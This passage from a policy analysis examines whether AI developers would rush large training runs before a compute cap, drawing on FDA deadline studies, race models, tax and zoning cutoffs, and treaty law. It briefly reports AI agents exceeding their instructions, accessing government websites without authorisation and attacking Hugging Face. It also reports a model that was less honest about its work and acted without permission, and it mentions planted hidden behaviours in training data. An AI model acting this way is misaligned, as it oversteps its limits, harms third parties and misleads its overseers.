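| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 95% | 12.3% |

These figures are estimates. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic are based on press reports of internal documents, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, on stock-market filings. The third column is calculated from spending totals that Epoch AI collected. The last column comes from Denain and Wu, who start their periods for the Chinese companies three to six months earlier. They warn that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending.

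Even so, AI developers could move a lot of compute into final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. If it had moved half of the rest into final runs, it would have spent about $2.75 billion on them, more than five times as much, without buying more chips or turning away customers.

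The price would be slower research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress in methods ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × R&D compute⁰·⁴⁵

If a developer halves the compute for experiments and keeps the same staff, progress slows to 0.5⁰·⁴⁵, or 73%, of its former pace. Over a 90-day rush, the developer would lose about 24 days of progress. That is a small loss compared with the value of an exempt model, though the exponents are rough and a research team short of chips might do worse than the formula implies.

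Taking chips from customers costs money instead. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips for 90 days cost $432 million. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a run of this size would have used less than 5% of it. According to Epoch AI's figures, each dollar Anthropic spent on compute for customers in 2025 brought in about $1.67 of revenue. At that ratio, taking all the run's chips from customers would mean giving up about $720 million in revenue, which is close to the $1 billion assumed earlier for C, the extra cost of finishing early. A developer would cut off its least profitable customers first, but some of them might never return.

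Anthropic appears to have the habits that such a shift would need. It holds daily meetings to decide how to divide its compute, according to Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*. In an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

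Only some of the chips that run a developer's models are available for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. A single large training run also needs chips with fast connections between them, but the chips that serve customers can be scattered across many sites.

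A developer can also rent a suitable cluster from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total, so developers could have bid for many other chips. If they had put a tenth of the world's working AI chips into rushed training runs, each using 100,000 H100-equivalents, they could have completed about 16 runs in 90 days. Rising rents and a shortage of experienced teams would probably have kept the number well below that.

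### What audited figures would reveal

Better records of how developers use their chips may become available. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check them. It also proposes capping the share of compute spent on making models more capable. Its sample disclosure lists 64% of compute as capabilities research, 19% as serving customers and 7% as idle, but these numbers only illustrate the format and don't describe a real company.

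Anthropic has published figures on its use of R&D compute for only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work took about 6% and research that AI carried out took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure measures how much compute went into final training runs.

Dean and Larsen's format would have the same gap, because it puts experiments and large training runs in one category. A developer could move half its experimental compute into a hurried run and still publish the same percentages. Detecting a surge would require a separate line for the largest runs. The auditor would already have the data, since the logs record each job's chips, hours and dates.

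### What a developer loses by training early

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so an early training run yields a weaker model than a later one that uses the same amount. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, four months of progress reduces it by a factor of 3^(4/12), or 1.44. If Larkfield trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in month 18, it will be about as good as one trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in month 22.

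For the same reason, a developer with long notice should wait before it starts training. Each month of waiting leaves one less month for training but improves the methods used in the remaining months. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and one year, and cannot change its methods once the run begins. The last two columns of the table show how much compute it would have needed to train an equally good model with the methods available at the announcement. The faster rate of improvement is hypothetical. All amounts are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

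| Start of run | Compute used | Worth, if methods improve 3× a year | Worth, if methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At announcement | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 months later | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| 6 months later | 6.3 | 10.9 | 19.9 |
| 9 months later | 3.2 | 7.2 | 17.7 |

If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the best length for a run that must end on a fixed date is 1 ÷ ln *g* years. That is about 11 months at threefold improvement and 5 months at tenfold. If the developer's stock of chips also grows fourfold a year, and it must fix the number it will use when the run starts, the two rates multiply. Threefold improvement in methods then gives a combined *g* of 12 and a best length of just under 5 months.

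With a year's notice, the largest training runs would therefore come in the second half of the year. Governments that saw no surge in the first few months could not conclude that none was coming. Longer notice would also let developers train better exempt models.

The calculation exaggerates the case for waiting, because developers can adopt some improvements partway through a run or continue training a model they already have. They might also start early to leave room for a second attempt. A developer that is late can still stop a run early. Larkfield's original run would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the time the cap interrupted it. If Larkfield planned from the start to stop there, its model would be smaller than it wanted but still trained with well over the 10²⁶ FLOP the cap allows.

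### How long an exempt model would stay ahead

The faster methods improve, the sooner a model trained within the cap can match an exempt one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that recent gains in model capabilities have come mostly from algorithmic progress. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital (2026) also reports this figure in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that it covers both pre-training and post-training.

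A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would thus have allowed most of that year's Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, one of backslashN's readers, thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably took more than that, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. That is almost exactly what 100,000 chips could do in the 90-day example. But Nesov also guesses that methods discovered since then have made compute about three times as effective, which would now let a developer train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If both guesses are right, a developer that had rushed to train such a model before a 10²⁶ cap would already have lost its advantage over rivals with the newer methods.

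The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how long Larkfield's head start would last, which is until better methods cut the compute needed to a fifth. If methods improve threefold a year, that takes about 17.6 months from the start of the run in month 18. A rival could then train an equally good model within the cap from about month 36, a year after the cap took effect. If methods improve tenfold a year, the rival could do so from month 26, and Larkfield would be ahead for only two months under the cap. An advantage that short is unlikely to be worth the $10 billion assumed earlier for V.

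The head start could last longer if the cap slowed research itself. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in two openly published models and found that even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the study counts only reported experiments and leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so rivals may not benefit from an improvement for some time.

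An exempt model could also help its owner find better methods. Tadepalli reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers. Even at the lower figure, Larkfield could use its exempt model to improve the smaller models it trained under the cap, and so stay ahead after rivals had matched the exempt model.

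Rapid progress in methods therefore makes rushing less valuable commercially, but not necessarily less dangerous. If a developer can train a far more capable model than it could a year earlier with the same chips, even a short interval before the cap takes effect is enough time to train a model that the cap's advocates would consider too dangerous.

### What developers did while limits were under discussion

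Calls for slower AI development grew between August and December 2026. Gun makers had increased production while Congress was still debating the assault weapons ban, so AI developers might likewise have increased training in response to talk of limits.

Anthropic certainly kept training models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. In early November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

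None of this establishes a surge. The comparison with the previous year includes months before the debate intensified, and AI assistance and larger research budgets can explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so a large bill for the third quarter of 2026 continues that trend. The clearest schedule changes were delays, including Anthropic's postponement of a pre-training run. Lotz notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. But if training efficiency triples each year, a run delayed by six weeks achieves what would have taken about 14% more compute on the original date, which offsets part of that disadvantage.

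The public evidence is also incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company moved a run forward because it feared a limit.

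## Safety work cut short to meet a deadline

A developer that brings a training run forward has to save time, and safety work is a likely thing to cut. To finish before the cap takes effect, Larkfield must start its run at least two months earlier than planned, which leaves less time for preparation. If anything then goes wrong, it has to choose between a shorter run and fewer checks.

### What a hurried developer might skip

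A developer short of time could run fewer trials on smaller models, which can reveal faults with little compute. It could also filter its training data less thoroughly, leaving in material such as instructions for making pathogens or text that someone has planted to give the model a hidden behaviour. The large model might then learn something that is hard to remove afterwards.

During the run, developers can test saved copies of the unfinished model and stop if a dangerous ability appears. While training is stopped, Larkfield's 100,000 chips still cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Before a cutoff date, the company also permanently loses a day of training for each day it pauses.

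Rushing may also weaken security. A developer that rents a competitor's cluster at short notice has to put its model's weights (the learned parameters) in a data centre whose defences it has had little time to check. If someone steals the weights, improving security later won't undo the theft.

A developer that is behind schedule is also tempted to declare the run finished too soon by cutting post-training, where developers do much of the work of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions. If the cap counts post-training compute, a developer that skips this work to meet the deadline might not be allowed to do it later.

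Testing a finished model can wait until after the cutoff date, because the model does not change in storage. Larkfield could stop training the day before the cutoff and spend the next year on tests, provided the treaty let it keep the exemption without deploying the model. The tests might reveal a flaw that only more training could fix, but Larkfield would know about it before selling the model.

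Later testing does not help if the model has already done harm. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. A developer that postponed such safeguards until after a cutoff date would run its most capable model without them.

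### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for quicker decisions. The FDA promised to decide 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

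In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and checked which ones the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons or gave a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In their first figures, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had one of these outcomes, compared with 3% of the others.

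The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also said the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the result considerably.

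A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), found the same pattern. It showed that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the FDA had deadlines. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers rushed the label and consulted outside experts less often, though only one of their two statistical models clearly linked approvals near the deadline to fewer consultations.

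FDA economists disputed this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected errors in the data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and reported that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no link between the timing of approval and later warnings or withdrawals.

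Independent researchers supported Carpenter's finding in the same year. Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and biological medicines approved from 2001 to 2010, and found that those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety problems of the others. But they counted FDA safety announcements as well as warnings and withdrawals, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their abstract, which katheride reproduces on the medical library blog *Hot Topics*, also reports that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of problems, so speed alone was not the danger. Perhaps reviewers approve the straightforward drugs quickly and are left with the difficult ones as the deadline approaches. If so, some of those drugs would have caused problems however long the review took.

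Studying December drug approvals avoids this difficulty, because drugs are no harder to assess in that month. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. No rule required this, and Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish work before the new year. In America and Europe, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than those approved in other months. They were no more novel than other drugs, and American drug companies had not timed their applications so that decisions would be due in December. The American estimate is only borderline significant, but the European one is stronger.

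These studies make it likely that officials check less carefully when they hurry, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The findings are more relevant to hurried tests of a finished AI model than to flaws introduced in training. By the time the FDA reviews a drug, the company has already designed it and tried it on patients, so a rushed official can approve the wrong dose or leave out a warning but can't change the drug. An AI developer rushing to meet a cutoff date would be making the product and checking it at the same time, and would profit from a favourable result.

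### Time pressure at AI companies

AI companies have already shortened tests for commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. That may be true, since an automated overnight test can replace weeks of manual work, but automation doesn't give people more time to notice problems they weren't looking for.

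In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause still allows OpenAI to lower its standards in response to a rival's rushed release.

In one counterexample, OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of its own researchers' test results. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and pressed ahead without asking permission, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had also stopped its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model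 learns by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company gave no date for resuming the run.

The company was under unusual pressure to be careful. Its agents' attacks had just become public, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that did not slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Even so, the case shows that a leading developer will sometimes act on a bad test result when that means losing a launch.

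A cutoff date would make the same decision much more expensive. Zeff reports that OpenAI chose to concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, so it gave up only one product and some months of revenue. If Larkfield stops a faulty run just before a cap takes effect, it can't lawfully train a replacement of that size, and it loses an exemption worth $10 billion in the earlier example. OpenAI's restraint over a release is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would abandon a training run in the last weeks before a cap.

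OpenAI's decision to hold back a model it had finished training is better evidence about what happens after the cap takes effect than before. A developer that finishes training before the cap can also delay release and keep its exemption, if the treaty doesn't set a release deadline.

### A race against rivals and a race against the clock

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* finishes first. If its AI is safe, it gets a payoff of 1 and each other team gets 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.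 If its AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

Suppose the leading team is ahead by *d* in capability and everyone knows it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. It would rather do so than lose if

s − d > s × (1 − h), which means s > d ÷ h

To stay in front, the leader must therefore keep its safety level no higher than *d* ÷ *h*. With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.8, the limit is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If the teams are equally capable, the lead is zero, so the safety level also falls to zero.

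The result assumes that safety work slows a team down and that only the first team to finish matters. Under a shared deadline, safety work still takes time, but every developer that finishes before the date is exempt. A rival that cuts corners does not change the date, so a developer with six months left and a four-month run can spend two months on safety without losing its exemption. A developer with only three months left has to shorten the run or the checks, even if its rivals are far behind. Developers that start late are therefore under the most pressure, including those that deliberately waited for better training methods.

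In the 2016 model only one AI is ever built, but several developers can finish before a cap's cutoff date, and each adds an exempt AI system. If five developers each train a system with a 95% chance of being safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five are safe is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The world could therefore be in more danger than after a race with one winner, even if each developer is more careful than that winner.

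The pressure may ease once the cap takes effect. No rival can then lawfully train a larger model, so Larkfield has less reason to rush its own into use. But it would still compete with the owners of other exempt models, and the first to reach customers might keep them.

### Making exemption depend on safety tests

Governments could try to remove the incentive to cut corners by exempting only models that pass safety tests. Larkfield's managers would then have to weigh the chance of finishing in time against the chance of passing. Suppose a rushed model has a 50% chance of passing and a carefully developed one has a 95% chance. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance of an exemption under three rules.

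| Rule for exemption | Hurried run | Careful run |
|---|---|---|
| Finish training by the cutoff date | 90% | 60% |
| Finish training by the cutoff date and pass the tests later | 45% | 57% |
| Finish training and pass the tests by the cutoff date | 40% | 19% |

In this example, if no tests are required, a hurried run has the better chance of success, because it has a 90% chance of finishing before the deadline, compared with 60% for a careful run. If tests are required but can come after the deadline, the careful run does better. It has a 95% chance of passing, compared with 50% for the hurried run, so its overall chance is 57% (60% × 95%) rather than 45% (90% × 50%). The third rule, which requires the tests to be finished before the deadline, favors hurrying again. Training has to end months earlier to leave time for the tests, and only 20% of careful runs would finish by then, compared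 with 80% of hurried ones. The overall chances become 19% for a careful run and 40% for a hurried one.

The main objection to the remedy is that it adds this second deadline. The deadline would also put pressure on testers, because several developers would probably submit their models in the same few weeks, much as drug approvals cluster before the FDA's deadlines. If testers lost funding for being late, they would have a reason to pass doubtful models.

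The second rule avoids most of this by separating the two dates. Developers would have to finish training by the cutoff date, then keep the model locked away until it passed its safety tests. They would still want a quick answer, since a locked model earns nothing, but they would no longer lose the exemption if the answer came late. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators re-examine approvals made during a rush before the drugs go on sale. For AI, a second group of testers could re-examine models that passed during the busiest weeks.

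The remedy also requires tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that the drug problems they studied could not be detected from the information available at review, and tests of AI models may similarly miss problems. If developers could keep adjusting a failed model until it passed, they might only teach it to do well on the tests.

A test at the end of the run also cannot detect that someone copied the weights in month 20, or undo an attack that the model carried out during training. An exemption rule could cover these risks by requiring minimum security and monitoring throughout the run, with an outside auditor present from the start. But a developer would have to know the requirements before starting the run. If negotiators published them a month before the cutoff date, Larkfield's run would already have been under way for three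 months.

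## Which date decides whether a model is exempt

Governments could take away much of Larkfield's reason to hurry by setting a cutoff date that falls before the cap takes effect. Tax authorities, town councils and commodity traders have used early cutoff dates for this purpose.

### Five dates on Larkfield's calendar

In Larkfield's case, the announcement was the leak of the draft in month 9. The run takes just under four months. With V = $10 billion and C = $1 billion, rushing pays if e, the chance of an exemption, is above 0.1. The table assumes that the leaked draft gives the cutoff date, and its values of e are invented.

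| Cutoff date | Month | Time to rush after the leak | e | e × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before talks | −6 | None | 0.05 | $0.5 billion |
| Opening of talks | 0 | None | 0.05 | $0.5 billion |
| Announcement | 9 | None | 0.05 | $0.5 billion |
| Signature | 15 | 6 months | 0.4 | $4 billion |
| Entry into force | 24 | 15 months | 0.8 | $8 billion |

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues uses the date the treaty enters into force, which gives developers the most time. A rush would add few models to the dozens already above the draft's limit, but the new ones could be far larger. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP finished the day before the treaty took effect would be a thousand times over the limit and still exempt.

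Setting the cutoff at signature would help less than it seems. Larkfield would have to start by month 11, using methods it had already tested, without knowing exactly when governments would sign. That might halve its chance of an exemption to 0.4, but rushing is worthwhile at any chance above 0.1. The surge in training would also come sooner, leaving less time for safety work.

Nobody can finish a run before a date that has already passed, so the remaining 0.05 is the chance of exemption if governments might still switch the cutoff to entry into force. If Larkfield sees a one-in-sixteen chance of that switch, and a 0.8 chance of exemption if it happens, then e = 0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05. At one in eight, e reaches 0.1 and rushing breaks even, so the early date discourages Larkfield from rushing only if it is at least seven-eighths sure that the date will hold. The same calculation applies if the draft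 leaks with the date left blank. If governments reveal a backdated cutoff only at signature, it comes too late to discourage anyone from rushing in the preceding six months.

The three early dates differ mainly in which models they cover. A cutoff at the opening of talks would also cover models that developers finished in the following nine months, before Larkfield had any reason to rush. A cutoff six months earlier would cover still more of these ordinary projects. An earlier date is useful if belief in a treaty grows gradually, so that no single day marks the announcement.

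An early cutoff removes the exemption but still allows the run. Larkfield could train its model in month 18 and sell access from month 22 until the cap took effect. If those sales covered the extra cost of hurrying, rushing would be profitable even without an exemption. Governments would also have to make Larkfield shelve a finished model, which is harder than preventing the training run.

### Taxes and building permits

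Finance ministers often apply a tax rise from the day they announce it. Britain raised its top rate of capital gains tax from 18% to 28% at midnight after the Budget of 22 June 2010, so investors could not sell at the old rate once they knew the new one. They did have a hint in May, when the incoming coalition government said it would tax many gains at rates close to those on income. Applying a rise immediately prevents the kind of rush that Britain caused by giving a year's notice of its 50% income tax rate, but people who guess that a rise is coming can still act early.

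American towns face a similar problem when they change their zoning rules. A landowner who hears that the council plans to ban petrol stations can apply for a permit before the vote. Courts in several states accept the pending-ordinance rule, which lets officials refuse an application that arrives while the change is under consideration. In *Boron Oil Company v. Kimple* (1971), Pennsylvania's highest court treated a change as pending once the council had resolved to consider a particular scheme and had advertised public hearings on it. Washington State instead generally judges a project by the rules in force when the developer files a complete application.

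The court cases show that officials can reject late applicants. They are poor evidence on whether the rule prevents a rush, because landowners it discouraged from applying never went to court. The Pennsylvania test is still useful for a compute cap because it ties the cutoff to a public act with a definite date. A newspaper leak would be a bad cutoff because, although Larkfield learned privately that the draft was genuine, a developer with fewer contacts might have dismissed the story.

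### Forests cleared after a date in the past

The European Union's deforestation law covers goods such as soy, beef, cocoa and palm oil. Importers must show that nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020 to produce them. The law entered into force on 29 June 2023, according to The Conservative's *Embracing the 12 Month Postponement of EU Deforestation Regulation*. The European Commission formally proposed it in November 2021, almost eleven months after the cutoff. The European Parliament had called for such a law in October 2020, so attentive landowners could have expected one before the cutoff, but they didn't know what the date would be.

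Companies' duties under the EU's deforestation regulation were due to begin in December 2024. Two postponements moved the start to December 2026 (*EU Countries Approve Another Year-Long Delay to Deforestation Regulation*), and the smallest businesses have until 30 June 2027 (European Commission, *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*). Neither postponement changed the test for the land itself (SDG News).

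If the cutoff had been the day the duties began, each postponement would have given landowners another year to clear forest. Negotiators of a compute cap should expect delays too, and a fixed cutoff would keep those delays from giving developers more time to train exempt models. No one knows whether the European cutoff has saved any forest, because companies still did not have to comply at the start of December 2026. Trellis' *Europe anti-deforestation law delayed* warned that a review due in April 2026 could lead to further changes, and landowners who doubt that a law will ever apply have little reason to respect its cutoff.

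The Amazon Soy Moratorium has a longer record. In 2006, after a Greenpeace investigation, large traders including Cargill, Bunge and ADM agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, 2021) gives the cutoff as July 2006, the month of the announcement. Farmers therefore had no grace period in which to clear more land.

Most of them complied. Mongabay's *Brazilian soy industry extends moratorium on Amazon deforestation* (2009) describes a satellite study of 630 areas cleared since the cutoff, which found soy on only 12 of them and on under 1% of the land sampled. The study was early, since farmers often wait a few years after clearing land to plant soy. Over the longer term, the share of new soy land in the region that came from forest fell from 30% in 2006 to 4% of the 6 million hectares added after 2008 (Federal University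 of Minas Gerais [UFMG], 2026).

Better law enforcement could explain part of the fall, but the low rate lasted through the presidency of Jair Bolsonaro, whose government weakened environmental policy. Farmers also seem to have taken the buyers' rule more seriously than the state's. Forest Trends' *Soy Sector Extends Moratorium On Amazon Soy. Now, Can They Expand It?* quotes a count of 115 farmers who had broken the moratorium since 2006, compared with over 600 who had broken Brazil's Forest Code. These figures suggest that the moratorium as a whole worked, but they don't show how much of the effect came from its early date rather than from satellite monitoring or the threat of losing customers.

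When the traders renewed the agreement in 2014, they moved the cutoff date from 2006 to 2008 to match the revised Forest Code, as Soybean & Corn Advisor (2014) reported. Farmers who had cleared land in the two years after the announcement could then sell their soy to those traders.

### A promise to hold still during trade talks

Governments sometimes raise tariffs before a trade negotiation so that they have something to concede. Before the Uruguay Round of talks began in 1986, the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade, wanted countries to promise not to do this, according to the newsletter SUNS (1986). A government could similarly rush to train a large model to strengthen its position in negotiations over a compute cap.

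Ministers made the promise, known as a standstill, in GATT's *Punta del Este Declaration* (1986). From 20 September 1986 until the talks ended, no participant would add trade restrictions that broke GATT rules or use trade measures to improve its bargaining position. SUNS (1986) pointed out that the standstill would not cover many "grey area" measures, which had no basis in GATT but might not be illegal.

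A surveillance body heard complaints but could not rule on them. The main sanction for breaking the promise was the effect on the talks. The European Community's delegate said the Community could block all or part of the negotiations if others broke it (SUNS, 1987). Participants could also raise measures that were not yet in force. Canada had meant to object at GATT's *Meeting on 21 June 1988* (1988) to a planned European levy on buckwheat, millet and canary seed, but understood that the Community had already dropped it.

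Not every government kept the promise. *"Way Forward Has to Be Found", Says Surveillance Body* (Raghavan, 1988) reports that eleven participants had made 23 complaints against seven others by the end of October 1988. GATT panels ruled against two American measures, a tax on imported petroleum and a set of customs fees. Raghavan also cites reports by international organisations, including GATT, that protectionist measures had multiplied since 1986. Nobody knows how many more measures there would have been without the promise, and some governments may have broken it without drawing a complaint.

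Negotiators later made cheating less rewarding. In GATT's *Mid-Term Meeting* (1989), they agreed to measure cuts to tariffs with no agreed ceiling from the rate a country normally charged in September 1986. Suppose a country had raised such a tariff from 10% to 20% in 1987 and then agreed to cut it by half. The tariff would have to fall to 5%, not 10%, so the increase gained the country nothing. Countries that had lowered barriers since June 1986 would get credit for doing so.

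A compute cap could combine a standstill with an early cutoff. Governments would promise at the start of talks not to train or sponsor models above the levels under discussion, and the cutoff would deny the exemption to any model trained in breach of that promise. Governments would need some way to see each other's training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China notify each other of major runs before they agree to any ban, and this would suit a standstill well.

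Trade ministers also covered the months between signature and entry into force. In the WTO's *Marrakesh Declaration of 15 April 1994* (1994), they promised that, from that day until the new World Trade Organization began work, they would take no measures that would undermine the results of the talks.

### What signing a treaty already forbids

International law contains a weak standstill of its own. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until the treaty takes effect or the state makes clear that it will not join. Rydberg (2024) explains in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* that the duty has become customary law, so it also binds states that are not party to the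 convention. This matters for a compute cap because the United States has never ratified the convention.

Legal scholars at Harvard drafted an early version of the rule in 1935 and gave the example of two states agreeing that one of them will not fortify part of its frontier. Before ratification, that state builds the forbidden fortifications. The scholars thought this would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that trained a forbidden model after signing a cap would be doing something similar.

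However, Larkfield's run in month 18 probably would not breach Article 18. The article binds governments, not companies, so the case for a breach would be stronger if a government had paid for the run or lent the chips than if it had failed to intervene. The standard is also high. Rydberg notes that a signatory need not obey a treaty's individual rules before the treaty binds it, and that nobody has settled how much damage counts as "defeat". One more model slightly above the ceiling would not defeat the purpose of most caps. A superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the MIRI draft, but no one could be sure before training whether a run would produce one.

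The cutoff date also affects the legal argument. If a treaty exempts every model finished before entry into force, a government can defend a run after signature by saying that the treaty allows it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had this weakness, because its text allowed the large American tests that followed signature. If the cutoff were signature or earlier, a government could not use this defense for a later run, though it might still argue that one model does not defeat the treaty.

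Article 18 also does not apply before a treaty is signed, and the Soviet Union moved its tanks beyond the Urals before signature. For Larkfield, this means the article does not cover the six months after the leak. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever found a state in breach of the article. Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call it one of the convention's most opaque provisions.

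States may still respect a treaty that has not entered into force. Johnson (2013) wrote in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that no state had tested a nuclear device after signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty had not entered into force 28 years after its adoption. The only countries that tested in those years, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had not signed it.

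This is encouraging, but signatories may have held back for other reasons, and states that wanted to test could decline to sign. Most experts think Article 18 forbids signatories from testing (Carlson, 2019). The restraint may also be weakening. The European Leadership Network (2025) warned that President Trump's talk of resuming tests and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification had made new tests increasingly plausible.

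A state can also end the duty with a public statement. In 2002, the United States told the UN that it would not join the International Criminal Court and that its signature therefore no longer bound it. That would be a drastic step for a country that wants only one more training run, because a cap would collapse without the United States or China.

### Applying part of a treaty early

Article 25 of the same convention lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* confirms that the provisions they choose are fully binding, which makes this a stronger tool than the vague duty in Article 18. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines let states apply its central prohibition provisionally from the time they ratified it, and the Arms Trade Treaty let them apply its main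 rules on weapons exports provisionally from the time they signed it.

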